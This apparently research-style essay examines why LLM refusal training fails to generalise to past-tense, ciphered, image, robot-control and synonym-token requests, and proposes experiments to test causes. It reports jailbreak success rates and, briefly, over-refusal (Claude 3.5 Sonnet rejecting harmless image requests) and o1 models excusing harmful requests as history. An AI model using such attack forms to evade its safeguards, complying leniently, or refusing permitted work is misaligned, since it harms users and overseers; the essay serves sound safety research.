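A written rule could extend further than a set of examples, because a model that works out what a request means can apply the rule in any language or format. OpenAI claimed substantial improvements on its hardest jailbreak tests, but independent results for requests phrased in the past tense are less encouraging. Andriushchenko and Flammarion obtained harmful answers to 84% of requests from o1-mini and 78% from o1-preview, compared with 88% from GPT-4o. With the stricter judge, the figures were 50%, 50% and 65%.

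Those rates probably understate the benefit somewhat, since the o1 answers were often less specific and less useful to an attacker. The test also covered OpenAI's input filters, which blocked an average of 78% of requests in the present tense and 27% in the past tense, so the filters failed to generalise too. In summaries of their reasoning, the models often acknowledged that a request might be harmful and then allowed it because it was about history. In those cases the model understood the request but applied the rule too leniently. More training on unusual formats would not necessarily correct that.

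Safe-completion training, which OpenAI introduced with GPT-5, shifts attention from the request to the answer. The model may answer fully, give only general information, or decline and suggest an alternative. In reinforcement learning, each response receives a helpfulness score h and a safety score s, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product:

```
reward = h × s
```

Suppose a detailed dangerous answer scores h = 1 and s = 0, a bare refusal scores h = 0.1 and s = 1, and a safe general answer scores h = 0.6 and s = 1. Their rewards are 0, 0.1 and 0.6. A seriously unsafe response gets no reward, however helpful it is, and the model learns to prefer the safe general answer.

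Yuan and colleagues illustrate the weakness of ordinary refusal training with two requests to o3 for the same technical information about igniting a pyrotechnic material. o3 fully answered the request that reads like an engineering question but refused the one worded more suspiciously. GPT-5 declined to give the details even for the innocent-sounding version. This is a single example, but it shows the dependence on wording that the method is supposed to reduce.

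OpenAI's evaluation used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. In a controlled comparison, OpenAI tested two models that differed only in safety training, one trained to refuse and the other trained with safe completion. The safe-completion model was safer on prompts with both legitimate and harmful uses, about as safe overall on openly malicious prompts, and more helpful. Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, rated 90% of its responses safe, against 87% for the refusal-trained model. GPT-5 also gave safe answers more often than o3, by 9 percentage points on prompts with mixed uses and 10 on malicious ones, but those two models differ in many other ways.

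These are the developer's own results, and they cover the ordinary range of ChatGPT requests, not matched requests in unfamiliar forms. Some benefit on unfamiliar forms is plausible, because a dangerous answer is dangerous however the user asked for it. But the model receives rewards only on its training prompts. If those contain no ciphers or robot commands, the model still has to extend what it learned to such inputs.

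GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.6 Sol both came after GPT-5, and one almost never complied in cipher while the other refused nothing on the physical robot. Neither Li and colleagues nor Sun and colleagues isolated the effect of safety training, so these results aren't evidence for or against safe completion. Future tests will also need to grade how harmful an answer is, because a simple count of refusals would treat a safe general answer as a failure.

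### The artificial and natural tests compared

| Test | What stays the same | Is the form absent from refusal training? | Evidence of ability in the new form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withheld task token (Jain and colleagues) | The operation and the text | Yes, by design | Correct outputs, but no results for safe requests |
| Past tense (Andriushchenko and Flammarion) | The topic, but not quite the meaning | Unknown | Not measured, but hardly in doubt |
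| Turns, images and languages (Broomfield and colleagues) | The content | Unknown | Partial checks, often showing poor understanding |
| Letter cipher (Li and colleagues) | The exact text, once decoded | Very probably | Measured with benchmarks and matched harmless requests |
| Robot control (Sun and colleagues) | The task and objects, but not the kind of response | Unknown | Not measured separately |

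The cipher experiment is closest to the artificial test because the researchers chose the mapping themselves. A company's safety data may include ciphers, but are unlikely to include that one. However, Jain and colleagues' model learned K before it learned to refuse, whereas Llama-3 8B learned the cipher after its safety training. The cipher experiment therefore tests whether refusal extends to an ability that the model acquires later. This matters in practice to anyone who fine-tunes a model for a new format, but it isn't quite the same as pretraining covering a language that refusal training missed.

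The main prediction from the artificial language held in the cipher, where ability carried over but much of the refusal did not. Refusal failed less completely than in the artificial language. With harmless practice material, Llama-3 8B answered 40.3% of encoded harmful requests, while the artificial-language models transformed 92.3% to 100% of symbols when a request contained a withheld token. The size of the gap means little, because one figure counts requests and the other symbols, and the scoring of the artificial test is uncertain. But real models may well carry over more of their refusal, since they learn about harm throughout pretraining. The classifiers' 80% AUC on encoded requests fits this explanation, because the signal of harm was weaker in the cipher but still present.

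The results are also consistent with the idea that refusal depends on which kinds of input the refusal training covered. Llama-3 8B gave no harmful answers in the cipher until it had learned to use the cipher, and encoded refusals then helped far more than the same refusals in ordinary text. The past-tense experiment is consistent with this idea too. Jain and colleagues' design implies that adding K to refusal training should have a similar effect, though they did not test this.

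Jain and colleagues reported no results for safe requests containing K, so their test did not show that models might refuse harmless requests because of their form. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused more than two thirds of the harmless image inputs for this reason, and the empty responses from newer Claude models may be another example.

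## What a synthetic result can and cannot establish

An argument from Jain and colleagues' small model to a deployed one runs as follows:

1. The small model learned to refuse unsafe requests, but it did not refuse them when they contained a withheld synonym.
2. It failed because refusal training covered only some symbols and because the model follows instructions by default.
3. Safety training in deployed models has the same weakness.
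4. Deployed models will therefore show the same gap between what they can do and what they refuse.

### From a withheld synonym to a deployed model

The failure is well supported for supervised fine-tuning, but less so for DPO and unlearning because of the doubts about scoring and the missing controls. The sample is also narrow, since all 1,000 items in the withheld-token test use the same two withheld tokens. More items would measure more precisely how one model treats those two tokens, but would not show how models treat synonyms in general.

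The evidence that coverage matters is fairly good, because K and D had similar pretraining histories and differed mainly in whether refusal training included them. But thin coverage explains only why a model might get K wrong, not which mistake it makes. A model that refused everything except requests it recognised as safe would also get K wrong, but by refusing harmless requests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did something like this when it refused most harmless instructions hidden in images. Jain and colleagues did not vary the model's default response to unfamiliar requests. They could have made unsafe items a much larger share of the refusal data and checked whether the model began to refuse K with safe text. Adding K to the refusal data would test coverage just as directly.

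It is harder to show that real safety training has the same weakness, because outsiders rarely know what the refusal data left out. There is good evidence that refusal depends on the form of a request. *Mood Matters* (2026) tested 16 models, two sizes from each of eight families, on requests phrased as commands and in other sentence forms. The conditional form was the worst case for every model, raising the attack success rate by 15 to 71 percentage points. Choosing the worst of several forms exaggerates the effect somewhat, since one form will come out worst by chance, but the same form is unlikely to come out worst for all 16 models by chance.

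*Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) proposes a cause: language models learn accidental associations between sentence patterns and subject areas. When the researchers put a pattern typical of step-by-step reasoning in front of 1,000 requests, OLMo-2-7B's refusal rate fell from 40% to 2.5%. The drop is compatible with narrow coverage, but the added text might also have pulled the model towards a competing task.

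Other failures have different causes. The robot controllers often misidentified the object in front of them, and OpenAI's o1 models sometimes recognised that a request was harmful but excused it as history. Narrow coverage is most convincing as an explanation for the letter cipher failures, because training on encoded refusals removed most of them, while training on the same refusals in ordinary text removed almost none.

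The conclusion would be too strong even if all three premises were true, because a deployed model may have filters, later safety training or a better grasp of what a request means. GPT-5.3 Instant, for example, hardly ever complied in the letter cipher. The premises support the claim that a deployed model may have such a gap. Researchers already knew this from testing real models, so the artificial language mainly gives them a possible cause that they can manipulate.

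### What a small model is for

The researchers have defended this kind of work in modest terms. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* describes the goal as developing "concrete hypotheses" that lead to experiments and tools, not necessarily explaining accurately why large models succeed. In the slides for the later paper, Jain and colleagues likewise present the controlled setting as a source of plausible hypotheses, and add that they checked some of their claims on Llama. The later paper itself goes further, calling the artificial language "well grounded" and concluding that several claims "directly transfer" to more realistic models.

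The modest defence is sound, but the work only partly meets the standard that defence sets. A hypothesis from a small model is useful if it predicts something new and someone then tests it on a larger model in a way that could prove it wrong. Wei and colleagues had already proposed mismatched generalisation in 2023, and the artificial language was designed to reproduce it. The new hypotheses are about the model's internals, especially the claim that the weight change responds to familiar unsafe inputs but hardly at all to inputs with a withheld token. The Llama checks used only ordinary prompts, so they could not test that claim.

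*Information Flow in Computational Systems* (2019), which draws on debates in biology and neuroscience, recommends that researchers first test their analytical tools on toy models whose workings are already known, before using them on large systems. In the artificial language, an experimenter knows that K and D name the same operation and that only D appeared in refusal training. Detecting a difference between K and D is therefore a minimum test for a measurement, and one that fails it is unlikely to find a coverage gap in Llama.

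Passing that test guarantees little. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a small transformer as a "model organism", a term borrowed from biology for a simple system that stands in for a complicated one. The paper checks its theory in this model, where every quantity is observable, but acknowledges that predictions about production models have to rely on proxies. According to the full title of *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026), the interpretability of model organisms "strongly depends on training methodology". Findings about a model's internals from one artificial language and one training recipe therefore need to be repeated with other recipes before anyone treats them as general.

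The comparison with biology is also imperfect. Biologists use mice partly because they cannot do the same experiments on people. *Generative Models as a Complex Systems Science* (2023) points out that a neural network can be fully simulated, so researchers can in principle record its full state at every step of a computation. Anyone with the weights of a large open model can therefore study that model directly, so access to internal activity is not a good reason to use a small one.

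The better reason to use an artificial language is control over training. *A systematic framework for generating novel experimental hypotheses from language models* (2024), which uses language models to suggest experiments on people, says this should be most useful where large human experiments are difficult, as with children learning to speak. The equivalent difficulty here is retraining a large model with one kind of input left out. An artificial language suits questions that require such retraining. It isn't needed to find out whether Llama refuses a request in Kannada, because anyone can send Llama that request.

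Used this way, a small model can show that a failure is possible. One clear counterexample would refute the claim that a model able to carry out two synonymous instructions will automatically refuse both. With the right controls, a small model can also show that a cause is sufficient under known conditions. If the failure appeared whenever K was missing from refusal training and disappeared whenever K was included, narrow coverage would be enough to produce the failure in that language. Real models might still fail for other reasons.

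A small model can also suggest what to measure in larger ones. Two good candidates are how strongly the weight change responds to a harmful request in an unfamiliar form, and the layer at which the activations for two equivalent requests diverge.

A synthetic result cannot establish a failure rate for deployed models, because the measured rate depends on choices such as how many symbols the experimenter withholds. It cannot rank training methods for production either. Even within the artificial language, DPO failed slightly less often than unlearning on withheld tokens at the higher learning rate and slightly more often at the lower one. A synthetic result also cannot be used to judge a particular system, because the system's training data, filters and users have no counterpart in the grammar.

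### Is the test too harsh or too easy?

The artificial setting differs from real refusal training in ways that could make the results too pessimistic or too optimistic.

The small model has only three million parameters. A larger model has more room to represent an operation separately from its name, which should help refusal spread from D to K, so the small model probably understates that spread. But larger models also acquire many more abilities that refusal training might miss, whereas the artificial language has only two withheld tokens, so the small model may also understate the number of gaps. More parameters do not reliably solve the problem, since in three of the eight families in *Mood Matters* the larger model was more affected by sentence form.

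Refusal training includes ten of the twelve task tokens. With so few tokens, the model has little chance to learn that names do not matter, which makes the test harsh. But the coverage is generous, since few developers could claim to have covered five sixths of the ways to ask for something. A test input also differs from familiar ones by only a single symbol.

The synthetic test represents every refusal with a single null token. This makes refusal very easy to learn, so near-perfect scores on familiar unsafe inputs are probably too optimistic. The effect on unfamiliar inputs is less clear. Training on a constant output does little to teach the model what unsafe requests have in common, but many real refusals are nearly as uniform. The test is probably too pessimistic about newer training that rewards partial or explained answers. It also cannot represent a safe general answer.

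A real model can attach refusal to an idea of harm it already has, but a model trained on a synthetic grammar cannot, because the labels are arbitrary. This is probably the main reason to think the synthetic result is too pessimistic. However, the labels also make the task too easy in one respect, because they are never ambiguous and never depend on what the user intends.

The small model has to answer without reasoning first. A reasoning model could first write down that K means the same as D and then apply what it learned about D. Writing out the decoded request had a similar benefit in the cipher experiment. Reasoning can also lead a model to comply, either by helping it understand an unfamiliar request or by producing a justification for complying. The synthetic test probably underestimates how well refusal generalises in models that reason. An experimenter could check this by training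 a version of the small model that rewrites each task token as a standard name before it answers.

More of these differences are reasons for pessimism than for optimism, at least about a single unfamiliar symbol. But nobody has measured how much each difference matters, so they do not justify adjusting the 92.3% to 100% compliance rates by any specific amount.

### Was memorising the best the model could do?

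A more basic objection is that the model could simply memorise the labels, because there are few symbols and the labels are arbitrary. If a task token may appear twice in an input, refusal training contains 68 labelled pairs of task tokens for each kind of text, or 136 in all. If safety fine-tuning used the same batch size as pretraining, the model saw each combination about 38,000 times on average. A network with three million weights can easily memorise 136 entries once it can tell the two kinds of text apart.

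An even smaller table would be enough. The two task tokens in a training item always have the same status, so the model needs to check only one of them. The table would then need 20 entries, one for each combination of the ten tokens and the kind of text.

The training data also do not favour a more general rule. Jain and colleagues describe no synonyms among the ten familiar task tokens, so refusal training never includes two names for the same operation with the same label. The rules "refuse this operation with unsafe-dominant text" and "refuse the symbol D with unsafe-dominant text" therefore fit every training example equally well. An ordinary refusal dataset, by contrast, is likely to include requests to "make", "build" and "construct" the same weapon, all followed by refusals. On this view, the model failed because the data were too limited, and the result is not evidence of a defect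 in refusal training.

This is a good objection to treating the compliance rates as typical, but the result is still informative because the model did not have to memorise. Pretraining had taught it to perform the same operation for K as for D. If it had represented that operation in one place and refusal training had acted there, refusal would have spread to K without further examples. The experiment suggests that learning the same function for two symbols does not guarantee that refusal will spread from one to the other.

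The cipher results also suggest that a shortage of synonyms in the training data doesn't fully explain the problem. Llama-3 8B had been trained on natural refusal data, presumably with many wordings of similar requests, yet it still answered many harmful requests in cipher. A cipher changes every symbol at once, though, so this is a harder test than replacing one word.

Both views predict failure on K, but they imply different remedies. If the data cause the failure, developers can include more wordings and expect refusal to spread to others. If refusal training attaches to particular symbols even when the data show that names do not matter, adding a wording will mostly produce refusal for that wording alone. The existing experiment cannot distinguish these possibilities, because its refusal training included no synonym pairs.

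### An experiment to separate the two explanations

A suitable language would have 48 operations with two names each, and the model would learn all 96 of these task tokens in pretraining. For 16 of the operations, refusal training would include one name and always withhold the other. The 16 withheld names would then test whether refusal generalises.

Refusal training would also include 32 names from the other operations. Let k be the number of complete synonym pairs among them, with both names receiving the same label. The remaining 32 − 2k names would each come from a different operation. The experimenter would run the study with k set to 0, 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16:

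| Complete pairs, k | Single names | Names in refusal training, including the 16 test operations | Operations covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32 | 48 | 48 |
| 4 | 24 | 48 | 44 |
| 16 | 0 | 48 | 32 |

As k rises, the number of names and the number of training items stay the same, while the number of operations falls. If refusal also spreads better, the improvement must therefore come from seeing synonyms treated alike.

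Each input should contain only one task token, so that a second token cannot affect the decision. The model should generate its output freely, and the test should include both safe and unsafe text. If R is the share of requests that the model refuses, a simple measure of how far refusal carries over is

```
        R(withheld, unsafe) − R(withheld, safe)
T  =  -------------------------------------------
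        R(familiar, unsafe) − R(familiar, safe)
```

T is 1 if the model distinguishes unsafe from safe requests as well with withheld names as with familiar ones, and 0 if it cannot distinguish them at all with withheld names. Suppose it refuses 99% of unsafe and 1% of safe requests with familiar names, and 40% and 5% with withheld names. The differences are 98 and 35 percentage points, so T is 35/98, or about 0.36. A model could not pass by refusing every request with withheld names, because it would score 0. The experimenter should also report how accurately the model transforms safe text, to confirm that it can still do the transformation.

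Training models with ten random seeds at each of three sizes, perhaps 3 million, 30 million and 300 million parameters, would show whether the result depends on scale or luck. Several seeds are needed because Bruijns and colleagues found that models that differ only in their seed can either generalise or memorise. Each seed should also have a new assignment of safe and unsafe labels. This would give 160 combinations of withheld name and seed at each size, instead of two names in what appears to be a single run.

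At the speed Jain and colleagues report, the smallest models would take about 130 hours on one graphics card for each training method, with 80 hours for ten pretraining runs and 48 for the 60 refusal runs. The larger vocabulary might require longer training.

| Result | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| T is low at k = 0 and rises towards 1 as k increases | The memorisation objection is largely right, and varied wordings are a promising remedy |
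| T stays low even at k = 16 | Refusal remains tied to symbols despite evidence that names do not matter, or pretraining never gave the synonyms a shared representation |
| T is already high at k = 0 in the larger models | The original failure depended on small size |
| T rises with k only in the larger models | Varied wordings help, but only if the model has enough capacity to use them |
| T falls as models grow | Larger models memorise the labels more readily, so scale makes the problem worse |
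| T varies widely between seeds | A single training run is not a reliable guide |

If T stayed low throughout, the experimenter would need to compare the activations for each pair of synonyms before refusal training. Similar activations would suggest that the model already had a shared representation that refusal training did not use, whereas different activations would suggest that pretraining had not produced one.

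Repeating the study with all three training methods would also show whether DPO or unlearning needs fewer synonym pairs than supervised fine-tuning. That would be more useful than comparing their failure rates when the data contain no pairs.

### Models trained from scratch on natural text

A positive or negative result in the artificial language would still leave out any real concept of harm. One intermediate step is to train moderately large models on ordinary text while controlling what they learn about safety. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, did this with models of 1.7 billion parameters. They scored web text for harmfulness and changed the pretraining data in stages. After the usual instruction and safety tuning, they trained the models further on harmless mathematics problems and measured how often attacks succeeded:

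| Pretraining data | Successful attacks after further training |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% |
| Only text rated safest | 43.8% |
| With harmful text rewritten in an educational style | 33.6% |
| With refusal dialogues as well | 25.1% |
| With articles explaining the moral issues as well | 20.0% |

Removing harmful text made the model slightly less safe on this measure, and teaching it about harm made it safer. This supports the suspicion that arbitrary labels make the artificial test too harsh, because refusal training has more to build on when a model has learned why something is harmful. The last three rows are cumulative, however, so the effect attributed to each addition depends on the order in which they were made.

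Before safety tuning, attacks succeeded 44% of the time against a model with standard pretraining and 11% of the time against a safety-pretrained one. Safety tuning brought both rates close to zero, but the difference reappeared after the mathematics training. The artificial-language models were likewise almost indistinguishable on familiar unsafe inputs. To tell which model learned more, a refusal test must therefore use unfamiliar inputs or be run after further training.

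In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) added short first-person comments on values to about 10% of pretraining documents. Some models received the comments throughout pretraining and others only in its final stage. Both groups trained on the same tokens, so the comparison isolates the effect of timing. Such a comparison is impossible with a commercial model whose training history is secret.

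On moral dilemmas unlike those in training, early comments outperformed late ones by about 4 percentage points in a model with 1.7 billion parameters and by 19 points in one with 3 billion. The larger model also trained on five times as much text, so parameters alone may not explain the difference. Still, an experimenter who tested only the smaller model would have badly underestimated the effect in the larger one, and even the smaller model was more than 500 times the size of the one Jain and colleagues used. But on resistance to jailbreaks, late comments alone did as well as early ones or better, so a finding about one kind of safety may not hold for another.

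Neither study withheld a form of request from refusal training, but both could be adapted to do so. Minder and colleagues' final training set has 300,000 conversations, about 30,000 of them based on safety prompts. An experimenter could remove every safety prompt in conditional form from one copy of this set, remove the same number of other safety prompts from a second copy, and train the same pretrained model on each. The difference in how often the two resulting models refuse conditional requests would measure the effect of covering that form in training. Because the team released its code, data and models, the experimenter would need to repeat only the last stage of training.

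Varying model size also takes fairly little compute. *Technical Manual for Toolkit for Confidence-Corpus Consistency, Corpus Absorption and Rule Learning* (2026) notes that one cloud GPU can fine-tune all the weights of models with up to about 1.5 billion parameters. It also describes the Pythia suite, whose models all saw the same public data in the same order. Giving several Pythia models identical instruction and refusal training would show how size affects refusal in unfamiliar forms, with the pretraining data held fixed.

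Conditional sentences are not exact synonyms for commands, and web text will contain many mixtures of the two. *The Role of Language Imbalance in Cross-lingual Generalisation* (2024) makes exact synonyms from natural text by duplicating a model's entire vocabulary, so that any English sentence can appear in either of two sets of symbols with the same meaning and grammar. The paper then fine-tunes models on language tasks in one version and tests them in both. The same method would work for refusal. A model could learn both versions in pretraining and receive refusal training in only one, except for a controlled number of topics covered in both. This would repeat the synonym-pair experiment with real requests and a real concept of harm.

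The 2024 study treats generalisation between cloned languages as an upper limit on what to expect between real ones, which also differ in grammar and meaning. If refusal failed to transfer between two copies of English, that would be a reason to worry that it would also fail when a request is translated into Kannada. But the limit applies only to languages with no symbols in common. Real languages often share names, numbers and borrowed words, which might help some refusals transfer that would not transfer between clones.
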